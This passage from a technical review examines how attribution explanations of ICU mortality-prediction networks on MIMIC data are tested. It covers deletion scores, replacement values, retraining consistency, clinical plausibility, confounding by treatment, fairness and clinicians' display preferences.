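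CPD also has a weakness, because its score can change with the order in which the program removes equally important inputs. Suppose a patient's logit is 0, for a risk of 50%, and four inputs contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2. If the program removes both positive inputs first, the risk goes from 50% to 12% and 2%, then back through 12% to 50%, and the changes sum to 0.96 for the probability of death alone. If it alternates between positive and negative inputs, the risk swings between 50% and 12% and the changes sum to 1.52, which is over half as much again. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate the score and say that methods should not use signs to order the cells.

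Integrated gradients had a CPD of 0.342 after 50 removals, which means that the predicted risk of death moved by 17 percentage points in total, counting both increases and decreases. Removing the cells that TIMING selected moved it by 18 points, and removing those that FIT selected moved it by less than one. The gap between TIMING and integrated gradients is small, about the size of the standard error of either method's CPD (0.021).

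#### The replacement value

Cancelling can't explain the whole reversal, because the tests also used different replacement values. A test may favour methods that compare each cell with the same value the test replaces it with. For example, suppose a patient's standardised lactate has been +2 for a day, with a weight of 0.8, and heart rate has just risen from 0 to +1, with a weight of 0.5. Replacing lactate with zero lowers the logit by 1.6, but replacing it with its previous value changes nothing. Replacing heart rate lowers the logit by 0.5 in both cases. A method that compares each value with zero ranks lactate first and scores better when the test inserts zeros. A method that compares each hour with the one before ranks heart rate first and scores better when the test carries the previous value forward.

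In an additive model the advantage is exact, since the attribution equals the change that the test will measure. Three papers that introduced a method and tested it on MIMIC-III mortality fit the pattern:

| Test | Replacement value | Best method | What that method compares a cell with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | previous measurement | FIT | what earlier hours would predict |
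| Crabbé and van der Schaar | patient's average over 48 hours | Dynamask | the same average |
| Jang and colleagues | zero | TIMING | zero |

Dynamask had a further advantage because, on these data, it searched for the largest shift in the prediction, which is nearly what the test measured.

Jang and colleagues also tried replacing removed values with the average instead of zero. The CPD after 50 removals fell to 0.172 for integrated gradients and 0.177 for TIMING, about half the scores with zeros. They probably used each patient's own average, because the average over all patients is zero in standardised data and would have given the same scores. If so, replacing a value that is constant for a patient, such as age, has no effect.

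Other methods lost about as much, so the halving is not evidence of favouritism. With 10% of the cells removed, using averages instead of zeros lowered ExtremalMask from 0.305 to 0.154 and integrated gradients from 0.549 to 0.243, so integrated gradients kept a clear lead over ExtremalMask. But TIMING's lead over GradientSHAP, 0.597 against 0.522 with zeros, disappeared, and both scored 0.250. The choice of replacement value seems more likely to change the ranking when two methods have close scores. It is still unknown whether it changes the ranking of FIT and integrated gradients, because the comparison with averages left out FIT and nobody has rerun the 2025 test with previous measurements as replacements.

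The two tests also used different patients, rules for filling gaps and network sizes. To separate the causes, a study would need to test every combination of replacement value and measure of change on the same trained network and patients. FIT may also have scored low in 2025 because it explains hourly shifts in risk, while the newer test measures how far the cells FIT chose move the prediction. If so, the low score would not be evidence against its explanations of those shifts.

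#### Deleting values that nobody measured

Filled cells distort deletion tests in ways that depend on the filling rule. In the earlier example of a single lactate result at hour 6, forward filling produced 42 identical cells that together added 1.05 to the logit. Deleting only the measured cell lowers the logit by 0.025, because 41 copies remain. Replacing a copy with the previous value changes nothing. A method that correctly ranks lactate first may therefore use most of its 50 deletions on one blood test and get almost no credit. A fair test would delete each result together with all its copies.

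Filling missing values with a constant avoids the copies. But if the constant is zero and the deletion test also inserts zeros, the network receives the same value for a deleted measurement as for a lab test that nobody ordered. Networks also learn from which lab tests staff order, so the deletion test then mixes the effect of the result with the effect of the order. If the network has missingness indicators, researchers have to decide whether to change those too, and they should report their choice.

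A method can easily pass a preservation test by ranking mean-filled cells last, because replacing them with the mean leaves the record unchanged. Jang and colleagues masked all the missing cells along with a share of the measured ones, so their preservation results may partly reflect how the network responds to filled cells. Yeo and colleagues replaced cells with values based on neighbouring ones, which makes impossible jumps less likely but leaves much of a steady abnormality in place.

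#### Deaths and survivors

An average score can hide the fact that a method works for only one group of patients. In a test with 900 survivors and 100 deaths, a method that scores 0.30 for survivors and 0 for deaths averages 0.27. That is higher than the average for a method that scores 0.20 for everyone, even though the first method explains nothing about the patients who die.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that attribution maps can score differently for two classes even in very simple data. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, in a noisy series of 150 steps, and the two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. The maps matched the pattern's known location better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but scored better on deletion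 for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

The replacement value mattered here too. For one convolutional network that had to tell a weak upward trend from a strong one, inserting zeros instead of noise raised the deletion score of integrated gradients from 0.33 to 0.72 for the strong trend but lowered it from 0.18 to −0.01 for the weak trend.

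Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion may not measure whether a map finds the right features. The warning is fair, but the known answers may also be at fault. These answers are based on the assumption that a good map covers the whole pattern, and a network may need only its edge. The tests also used convolutional networks on single series, so the size of the effect in a GRU with 32 variables is unknown. Reporting results for deaths and survivors separately would reveal the effect and takes little extra work.

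#### Comparison with a random ranking

A deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score from random deletions. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) included a random ranking when they tested three networks on three MIMIC-IV tasks, one of which was mortality prediction. They combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score, using about 1,000 patients per task.

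| Method | Network and task pairs in which it beat a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

DeepLIFT did worse than chance in a third of cases, so it should be tested on the particular network before clinicians are given its explanations. All three of those cases involved networks with attention layers, so it may still suit a plain recurrent network. For networks with attention, a method that weights the attention by its gradients beat chance in all six cases and beat integrated gradients in four. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results rather than an hourly grid, so the ranking of methods may not hold for the GRU.

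Deleting cells also produces records unlike any in the training data, and the network's response to them may be erratic. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, avoided this by retraining. They replaced the cells ranked most important with the variable's average in both the training and the test data, trained a new network and measured its accuracy, repeating this in steps of 10% until all cells were replaced. A lower average AUROC across the steps indicates a better ranking. For an LSTM that predicted death in hospital, it was 0.909 with a random ranking, only slightly lower at 0.899 with integrated gradients, and 0.774 with ArchDetect, which tests each cell's effect on an otherwise all-zero record.

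This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, but the two teams used integrated gradients differently. Meng and colleagues drew the method's reference input at random, with each entry between 0 and 1, so it does not describe any particular patient. ArchDetect's zeros would match the replacement value if the team had standardised the inputs.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. A faithful method ranks urea nitrogen first for the earlier model, which uses urea nitrogen and ignores creatinine. But once the researchers remove urea nitrogen and retrain, the new network learns to use creatinine instead and predicts almost as well, so the faithful method scores badly. The retrained test is therefore better suited to finding which measurements carry information about death than to checking an explanation of one existing network.

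### Repeating the explanation on retrained networks

Two training runs on the same data give different networks. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, measured how this affects explanations of death predictions in MIMIC-IV. They trained ten copies of an LSTM-based network that differed only in the random seed and ten that differed only in the order of the training data, and computed SHAP values for each. The SHAP values scored 0.024 on the paper's consistency measure, where 1 is best.

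The score is based on how easily a classifier can tell which of two networks a map came from. If, as the paper's definitions suggest, the score equals one minus the measure of separability, 0.024 means the classifier was right about 99% of the time. This overstates the problem for a clinician. If one network's attributions were always 10% larger than another's, a classifier could separate them perfectly even though both ranked every variable in the same order. Rank correlation, or the number of variables that two top-ten lists share, would better reflect what a reader sees.

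Evidence from lending data suggests that the lists differ too. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that networks retrained on a German credit dataset shared, on average, just over one of their top attributes for the same applicant. That number may not apply to intensive care, but it shows that retrained networks can disagree even about the most important attributes.

A sound explanation method can produce different maps for two networks trained on the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes two LSTMs that predict acute kidney injury from health records and differ only in their random seed. When the researchers altered the records to stress the networks, the two changed their decisions for different patients. The networks had learned different things, so faithful maps of them should differ.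 Similarly, one mortality network might rely on urea nitrogen while another, trained with a different seed, relies on creatinine. A clinician told that "urea nitrogen raised the risk" would then have an accurate explanation of the first network, but one that depends partly on its random seed.

The first step, as with neighbouring time steps, is to run the method twice on the same network to see how much of the disagreement is noise. If those two maps agree but the maps from retrained networks do not, the networks themselves differ. In that case, grouping related variables, such as the kidney tests, will remove some of the disagreement.

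Another remedy is to average the predictions of several networks and show the clinician the result as the risk. With integrated gradients, the explanation of that risk is the average of the networks' separate attribution maps. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* found that such groups of networks gave more consistent attributions.

Watson and colleagues trained ten networks together, with a penalty whenever a classifier could tell their explanations apart. Consistency on MIMIC-IV rose from 0.024 to 0.101, and accuracy hardly changed (77.3% against 78.0%). By the same reading as before, the classifier was still right about 95% of the time. A second measure of consistency rose only from 0.155 to 0.179, so the training made the explanations more consistent but did not remove the differences between them.

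Some papers report a stability measure that does not show whether explanations agree across training runs. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) deletes the top 15% of inputs for five networks trained from different seeds and divides the standard deviation of the fall in AUROC by its mean. This ratio would be zero if all five networks lost the same amount of AUROC, even if entirely different cells had been deleted for each. Explanations based on a network's internal features can also be unstable. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) could match only 21% of the learned features in a middle layer across three seeds.

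### A minimum test report

None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, and the numbers of runs below are reasonable minimums, not an established standard. With this information, a reader can at least see which faults the researchers looked for.

| Test | What to report | What counts against the map |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | The artificial task, the network's accuracy on it, and whether the network responds to cells that the key calls irrelevant | Cells with no effect on the output rank near the top |
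| Random weights | Rank correlation between the maps before and after, over cells that differ from the reference | The correlation barely falls |
| Deletion | Two replacement values, one of them different from the method's reference; changes one at a time and together; deaths and survivors separately; 20 random rankings | The method does no better than the random rankings for either group |
| Retraining | Maps of the same patients from five networks, with their predicted risks, and two runs on one network | The leading variables change although the predicted risk does not |

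The deletion row should also state how many cells the researchers removed and whether they removed forward-filled copies together with the original result. In a grid of 1,536 cells, 50 cells are about 3% of the record, and the 20% that some tests remove is about 307 cells.

Computing time is a weak reason to leave out these tests. Fan and colleagues estimated that KernelSHAP would need 300 hours for 137,778 patients, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, computing attribution maps for 1,000 patients on each of five retrained networks would take about 11 hours. Integrated gradients is much faster.

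## Testing whether an explanation makes clinical sense

An attribution map can pass every test of faithfulness even when the network it describes has learned something false about disease. Detecting such an error takes medical knowledge, so researchers also check whether explanations agree with what clinicians know. If a clinician finds a map implausible, the method may have misdescribed the network, or the network may have learned something odd. A plausible map is only weak evidence that the method described the network correctly, because a program could produce one without any network by marking every low blood pressure and high creatinine reading as important.

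### Lactate as supporting evidence

Jang and colleagues support TIMING partly by arguing that its explanations are clinically plausible. They show its attribution maps for two patients who died, whose predicted risks of death were 62.5% and 89.8%. Lactate stands out in both maps, and they cite studies that link high lactate to death. For one of these patients, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, which give signed attributions, also highlighted lactate. Methods that give unsigned attributions did not clearly do so, which Jang and colleagues take as a sign that those methods explain the model less well.

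That conclusion follows only if the network relied on lactate for this patient. If it relied on urea nitrogen and breathing rate, the maps without lactate were the accurate ones. Researchers could test this by replacing the patient's lactate with the average in every hour and rerunning the network. A fall in predicted risk from 62.5% to 35% would support the lactate maps, and a fall to 61% would count against them. TIMING, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP performed best in the deletion test across all patients, but that result does not confirm the lactate row of any one patient's map.

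A reviewer can also find medical literature to support almost any pattern. Jang and colleagues show maps for two survivors, with predicted risks of 2.0% and 8.1%, and write that lower blood pressure promotes stability. They cite studies of treatment to lower blood pressure, which aims to prevent heart disease and strokes over years. In intensive care, low blood pressure is a standard danger sign, so a doctor there would question this explanation, while a reviewer who knew only the references would accept it.

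Li, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data*, make a similar argument for a transformer that uses clinical notes, hourly measurements and monitor waveforms from the first 24 hours of 4,729 stays in MIMIC-III. The paper presents three patients who died, each chosen because one type of data contained a striking feature, such as a breathing rate that rose from 20 to 50 a minute. Because the patients were selected this way, their explanation maps are weak evidence about the maps for other patients.

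A fairer test would draw patients at random and mix in decoys, such as maps from a network with random weights. Raters who accept the decoys as often as the real maps are judging the variables rather than the explanation. This is a realistic concern because Hardt and colleagues found that raters accepted findings chosen without any network almost as often as those from the best method.

### What a clinical reviewer checks

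After identifying the top variable, a reviewer should first check the direction of its effect. Li and colleagues did this for the Glasgow Coma Scale by plotting the attribution of every total score among the 485 patients who died. A perfect 15 lowered the predicted risk of death, and scores from 3 to 7 raised it. An explanation is much less likely to look right by luck across many patients than in a single map. For potassium or temperature, the reviewer should expect both very low and very high values to raise the predicted risk.

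The size of an attribution should also fit the clinical importance of the measured value. If a normal potassium of 4.1 mmol/L adds 0.9 to the logit and a lactate of 8 mmol/L adds 0.1, the reviewer should ask why. The network may have combined potassium with another variable, or the reference input may have come from an unusual patient.

The timing in a map is easier to judge against the patient's chart. If blood pressure collapsed at hour 20 but the map attributes the prediction to hour 44, the cell at hour 44 may hold a copy of an older reading. The network may also have failed to retain information about the collapse, which would be a fault in the model rather than the map.

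Confusion over units can make a sensible explanation look alarming or hide an error. A lactate of 9 is normal in mg/dL but life-threatening in mmol/L. If a display shows only the standardised value, such as +2.0, the reviewer cannot tell that a program has mixed up the two units.

The reviewer should also ask whether each leading input describes the disease or the staff's response to it. Li and colleagues removed words such as "die" and "dying" from the notes to avoid leaking the outcome, but in one patient who died, their method highlighted "dnr/dni" ("do not resuscitate, do not intubate"). They count this as a success because the term is strongly associated with death. The network may well have relied on the term, but a doctor learns nothing about the illness from it, because it records a decision to limit treatment. That decision itself affects whether and when the patient dies.

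### An attribution is not the effect of changing the input

A plausible attribution does not show how a change in treatment would affect the patient, because the network learned only which patients died under the care they received. Even if lactate raised the predicted risk, a clinician cannot conclude from this that lowering it would help.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia could safely be treated at home. One of the models learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because staff had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low. A neural network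 predicted deaths better than logistic regression (AUROC 0.86 against 0.77), but the team chose logistic regression because the network might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see.

A faithful attribution for asthma in such a network would be negative. It would help predict deaths as long as staff kept treating asthma in the same way, but it would be badly wrong as a guide to who needs less care.

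The error goes the other way with vasopressors. Suppose 100 patients in severe shock receive norepinephrine and 40 of them die, although 70 would have died without it. Another 900 patients do not need the drug, and 45 of them die. A model whose only input is whether the drug is running will learn to predict a 40% risk of death for patients on it and 5% for the rest.

| Quantity | Comparison | Change in logit |
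|---|---|---|
| Attribution of norepinephrine | 40% with the drug, 5% in patients who did not need it | +2.54 |
| Effect of norepinephrine on treated patients | 40% with the drug, 70% for the same patients without it | −1.25 |

Adding blood pressure and lactate as inputs would shrink the attribution to the drug, because they account for part of the shock's severity. The attribution could match the drug's true effect only if the inputs captured everything that led staff to start it.

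An explanation can also link the same treatment to both higher and lower risk of death. Yeo and colleagues found a pattern in their model's internal data that they labelled as mechanical ventilation with respiratory failure. The odds of death were 4.85 times as high in patients with this pattern as in those without it. For another pattern, labelled as effective ventilation with adequate oxygenation, the odds were 0.16 times as high. The two patterns separate patients whose lungs were failing from those who were getting enough oxygen, so neither figure estimates the effect of ventilation.

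### Age, sex and ethnicity

The GRU of Tonekaboni and colleagues receives age, sex and ethnicity every hour. Suppose a column marks Black patients with 1 and everyone else with 0, and each hour's 1 adds 0.01 to the logit. No single hour's value would appear in a list of leading inputs, but the 48 values together add 0.48, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 15%.

Attributions also depend on the reference input. With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients gives ethnicity an attribution of 0 for every patient coded 0 and +0.48 for every Black patient. If the reference is the average patient and 10% of patients are Black, the figures become −0.05 and +0.43. A reader who sees only the zeros may wrongly conclude that ethnicity doesn't affect the network's predictions for white patients, when white patients are the comparison group for everyone else.

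Some methods give ethnicity almost no importance, regardless of how the network uses it. Dynamask, as Crabbé and van der Schaar used it on these data, gives no importance to values that stay constant, and FIT scores only what is new in each hour. A score of zero for ethnicity from either method is therefore not evidence about whether the network uses it.

A large attribution to race from a suitable method shows that the network gives different risks to records that differ only in race. Whether that is unfair depends on the reason. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, with arterial blood tests. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A network that predicts a higher risk for a Black patient with a reading of 94% may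 be correcting this error or reproducing worse care that Black patients received in the past, and the attribution would look the same in both cases.

Patients who are too ill to answer questions on arrival may have their ethnicity recorded as "unknown". A positive attribution for that category could then reflect severe illness.

A zero attribution does not establish fairness either. If researchers delete the ethnicity column, its attribution disappears, but the oximeter error remains in the data and the network can no longer correct for it. Other inputs can also stand in for the missing one. Height, haemoglobin and creatinine all differ on average between men and women, so a network can partly infer sex from them. Yeo and colleagues' models exclude age, sex and ethnicity but include height and weight. Clinical notes provide even more of this indirect information. Adam, Yang and colleagues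 (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from notes stripped of explicit references to it, although human experts could not.

Using MIMIC-IV, Meng and colleagues found that mortality models relied on demographic inputs, and that the reliance on race differed between groups of patients. Staff had also used mechanical ventilation differently for patients of different ethnicity, sex and age. A network can therefore learn this unequal treatment from the records even without demographic inputs.

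To judge fairness, researchers have to compare predictions with outcomes in each group. Suppose the average predicted risk is 12% for both white and Black patients, but 12% of the white patients and 16% of the Black patients die. The network underestimates Black patients' risk, and a high-risk alarm would miss more of them. This could happen even if ethnicity had zero attribution in every prediction, so an attribution map can't replace the comparison, though it can help explain a gap that researchers have already measured.

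### Patterns that a clinician can name

Single cells are also hard for a clinician to judge, so Yeo and colleagues explain a model through patterns in several variables over time. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

The method leaves the trained model unchanged. The model holds a list of numbers for each measurement it has read, and the autoencoder learns 1,280 patterns from which it can approximately rebuild these lists. Each pattern has a few variables and up to four time windows, the "temporal islands" of the paper's title. A penalty during training encourages a pattern's variables to come from one organ system. Another small network then selects the 64 windows that best account for a patient's prediction. A language model names each pattern from its three main variables,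 its odds ratio for death and example patients. For instance, it labels a pattern of rising urea nitrogen and creatinine and falling urine output as acute kidney injury with low urine output.

Some patterns make less clinical sense. One for severe acidosis includes an intermediate-acting insulin, perhaps because the two tend to occur together in patients with diabetes. Another, for stable blood pressure, includes a marker of heart failure that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

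None of the five models that Yeo and colleagues explained is a recurrent network, and their method would not transfer directly to a GRU. It needs internal numbers that each belong to one variable at one hour, whereas a GRU mixes all variables into a single memory. Results on STraTS, one of the transformers, suggest that this mixing matters. The method did poorly on STraTS, which repeatedly averages its internal numbers and so blurs the differences between measurements. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging step, the method's deletion score on MIMIC-III mortality rose from 0.015 to 0.044.

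#### Agreement with organ failure scores

Yeo and colleagues tested plausibility without human judges by using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). For example, a creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL scores 1 point for the kidneys, and one above 5.0 scores 4. The test measures whether a method gives more credit to measurements that score points than to the rest. The result is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

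These results are for one transformer, averaged over mortality, readmission and length of stay in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The deletion score is the average change in the prediction as the program replaces a growing share of the top-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other values.

| Method | Deletion score | Agreement with SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.589 |
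| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 |
| Dynamask | 0.032 | 0.503 |
| WinIT | 0.030 | 0.611 |
| Random ranking | 0.003 | 0.502 |

WinIT agreed best with SOFA, yet its deletion score was less than half that of Yeo and colleagues' method. They had to adapt WinIT to irregular records, which may have hurt its performance. Even so, the result illustrates how a more plausible method can be less faithful. All the SOFA agreement scores were also fairly close to chance.

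SOFA is a questionable standard for judging these explanations. It does not include lactate, so by the published description a map that ranks lactate first scores lower, although Jang and colleagues count that ranking as a success. It includes points for vasopressors, so a map scores higher for highlighting treatment. Only abnormal results count as important, although a faithful explanation of a low risk should often highlight normal ones. This may be why Yeo and colleagues' method scored 0.756 for mortality in MIMIC-III but 0.312, far below chance, for length of stay in MIMIC-IV with the same type of transformer. A program that ignored the model and marked every measurement with a SOFA point would get the maximum score of 1.

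#### Ratings by four clinicians

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the pattern labels on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. They most often complained that labels were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for variables that could not distinguish one kind of shock from another.

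The clinicians agreed only modestly on individual labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of raters. The study included no decoy labels, so it is unclear how high a wrong but plausible label would have scored.

The ratings also measure how well a label fits a pattern, not whether the model uses that pattern to predict death. Yeo and colleagues tested use separately and found that removing the 26 patterns ranked most important shifted the predicted risk by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for patterns removed in random order. But much of the dictionary seems to reflect the data more than the model. When Yeo and colleagues matched the patterns from one model to those from the other four, between 78% and 88% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with less than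 1% by chance. The models agreed much less on which patterns mattered for prediction. Kidney tests rise together in any hospital, so clinicians would probably approve of a kidney pattern whichever model it came from.

In a second test, a language model wrote two short explanations of each of 50 predictions, one from the patterns and one from integrated gradients. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the pattern version in 39 cases and the other version in 4 for identifying clinical concepts. On how faithfully each text conveyed its source, 42 cases were ties. The clinicians' agreement on individual cases was again close to chance.

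The preference probably depended on the labels. When a language model was the judge, it preferred the pattern version 33 to 15 with labels but only 24 to 23 without them. When the language model could first group the integrated gradients results into its own concepts, that version won 39 to 11. Both versions came with the patient's full table of measurements, so a language model with medical knowledge could write a convincing account from either. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation of this kind need not reflect the model's reasoning.

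#### Three kinds of replacement

The lead of Yeo and colleagues' method in the deletion test depended on what the program substituted for the deleted measurements. The scores below are for the transformer on which the method agreed best with SOFA relative to its competitors.

| Replacement | Yeo and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Models, out of five, on which Yeo and colleagues' method scored highest |
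|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's nearest value of the same variable | 0.086 | 0.060 | 4 |
| None (the measurement disappears from the record) | 0.197 | 0.112 | 2 |
| The variable's median in the training data | 0.092 | 0.100 | 1 |

Yeo and colleagues treat the nearest value as the main test because it gives the most realistic records. This choice is reasonable but favours their method. The median favours integrated gradients for a similar reason, since they used it as that method's reference input. Their method won only once with the median, by 0.099 to 0.098, which is effectively a tie.

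### Organ scores inside the model

Yeo and colleagues look for clinical concepts in a finished model, whereas Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, require the model to predict through such concepts. Their model is an LSTM, which is closer to the GRU than any model Yeo and colleagues tested. It uses 87 changing variables and 24 fixed ones, including age, race, ethnicity and diagnoses on admission, from 22,944 stays in MIMIC-IV.

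At each hour the model predicts the worst SOFA score that each of the six organ systems will reach in the next 24 hours, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also produces a weight between 0 and 1 for each organ system. The risk of death within 24 hours is then

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{6} \alpha_j\, s_j\Big)$$

where $s_j$ is the predicted score for organ system *j* and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. If the kidneys have a score of 0.75 and a weight of 0.8, they contribute 0.6 to the logit.

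Kumar and colleagues compared their network with the same network without the organ scores. The AUROC was 0.923 with the scores and 0.909 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explaining predictions through concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least on this task. For one patient who died 80 hours after admission, the model first gave most weight to the liver and later to the kidneys. As the predicted risk rose, it also gave more weight to the lungs and the nervous system.

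Scores and weights can't be negative, so the sum is never below 0 and the formula never gives a risk below 50%, even for a patient with no organ failure. Either the published formula leaves out a constant or the predicted risks are far too high. The AUROC would not reveal inflated risks, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. A healthy organ also can't lower the predicted risk, so the explanation can't show which findings favor survival.

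The weights cause a subtler problem because they come from layers that take the patient's whole record as input, including race and ethnicity. Suppose two patients both have a kidney score of 0.75, but the network gives one a weight of 0.2 and the other a weight of 0.8 because of their recorded ethnicity. The kidneys then contribute 0.15 for one and 0.60 for the other. The split between organs is arithmetically exact, but the explanation attributes the whole difference to the kidneys. It can't show the effect of ethnicity, which is not one of the six concepts.

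Kumar and colleagues show that the predicted organ scores are close to the actual ones, and conclude that the explanations rest on expert knowledge. This agreement supports the scores but not the weights, which were not reviewed by clinicians or checked with a deletion test. Kumar and colleagues also note that SOFA can be misleading, since it treats high bilirubin as a sign of liver failure, but bilirubin also rises when red blood cells break down.

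### When plausible explanations hide mistakes

Researchers who choose explanation methods by how sensible the results look favour methods that make a model look sensible. Suppose a network has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia, and researchers compare two methods of explaining its predictions. The first gives asthma a negative attribution, and reviewers rate the method poorly. The second gives asthma zero and credits age and breathing rate. Reviewers prefer it, so the researchers adopt the method that hides the dangerous rule.

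An experiment by Yeo and colleagues suggests that keeping each pattern within one organ system makes the patterns easier to name but less faithful to the model. When they dropped the penalty that enforces this, the deletion score on MIMIC-III mortality rose from 0.149 to 0.184, and the share of patterns with at least two variables from the same system fell from 92% to 37%. The model apparently combines variables across organ systems. Kumar and colleagues' design is more restrictive, because its six organ scores cannot reveal an unexpected rule.

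Defenders of plausibility tests can reply that a model that predicts deaths well in new patients must have learned a good deal of real medicine, so a method is probably at fault if its maps never highlight anything a doctor would recognise. This is a fair argument for rejecting a method whose maps look random over thousands of patients. It is much weaker for choosing between two reasonable methods or judging a single map, because networks also use treatments and staff's choice of tests to predict deaths.

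A better reply is to test first whether a method is faithful to the network, using deletion and the other tests that do not depend on medical opinion. If the method passes, an implausible map is evidence about the network. A clinician who sees a negative attribution for asthma can then ask why, as the doctors did in the 1990s, and the researchers can retrain the model or restrict its use. This works only if the clinicians' verdict does not influence which method the researchers keep.

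## Presenting an explanation to intensive care staff

Doctors in the 1990s could question the asthma rule because they could read it. An attribution map for one patient has 1,536 numbers, and few clinicians on a ward round have time to read even fifty, so someone has to choose which numbers to print and how to word them. Published models offer little guidance on this choice. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) found 64 studies that reported explanations, but most described a model's behaviour across all patients and few showed how an explanation would change what clinicians do. Since 2019, several teams have asked clinicians what they want to see.

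### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want*, a year before Tonekaboni's team published the GRU. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and five of the ten were still in training. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm warning that a patient they had not been worried about was about to have a cardiac arrest. The emergency staff imagined a triage score that put a patient who looked well in a high-risk group.

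Both groups wanted to know which variables led to the prediction, so that they could compare these with their own reasoning and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and suggested reporting only the very certain ones. They did not expect perfect accuracy, but wanted to know what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. They liked the idea of seeing examples of similar patients when working out a diagnosis, but not under the time pressure of intensive care. They also questioned what "similar" would mean, since two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways.

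The team used these answers to draw up three criteria for judging an explanation. Domain-appropriate representation means the explanation suits the task and leaves out what staff already know or cannot use. Age, for example, is not worth highlighting if staff would do the same for a patient of any age. Potential actionability means the explanation helps staff decide what to do next, such as checking on the patient or ordering a test. Consistency means the explanation changes noticeably when the prediction changes, and does not change just because someone built the model differently.

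Researchers can test consistency without clinicians by comparing maps from neighbouring hours and from retrained networks. The first criterion needs more care. If age accounts for a fifth of the difference between a patient and the reference, and a display leaves it out, the remaining reasons will seem to explain more than they do. Age can move to a second screen, but the total should still include it.

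Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held two online group interviews of about 35 minutes each with three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. Staffing problems kept consultants from taking part. Much of the discussion was about whether a patient was ready to leave the unit, which is a slower decision than answering an alarm.

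These clinicians cared more about trends than about single values, and one nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients. A doctor who reviews charts by "totting up organ systems" suggested that a display could flag which systems were holding a patient back. The group wanted a short summary that they could click for more detail. Another doctor disliked systems that recommend actions, preferring to see the evidence and decide. This doctor worried that a list of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth. Several said they learn things from the end of the bed that no computer records, such as how ill a patient looks.

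Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, half of whom had more than 20 years' experience. The interviewers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's early warning score sets off an alert. The score is the sum of points for abnormal vital signs.

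| What participants raised | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| An explanation should prompt a review of the patient, alongside everything else staff know | 12 |
| Usable data such as physiological trends, instead of routine facts such as length of stay | 10 |
| The patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Short, simple explanations that staff can choose to open | 7 |
| The model's certainty and possible bias | 6 |

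Each figure is the number of people who mentioned a subject at least once, so it is a minimum for how many are interested in it. The eight people who did not mention certainty may still want to see it.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) is the study closest to a mortality display. In three focus groups, 21 nurses and doctors from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh criticised five prototypes that used Shapley values to explain a predicted risk of death in hospital. They preferred percentages to odds, and they preferred a single bar for all the features derived from blood pressure to a separate bar for each. They used the raw values and graphs to look for errors and to find each child's usual level. They wanted the baseline risk shown prominently, because a prediction of 40% is more alarming if the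 usual risk is 2%. They also wanted the trend in risk, since a recent rise may matter more than a high risk that has lasted for days. They discounted a high risk based on a low coma score if staff had sedated and paralysed the child.

### Where the answers conflict

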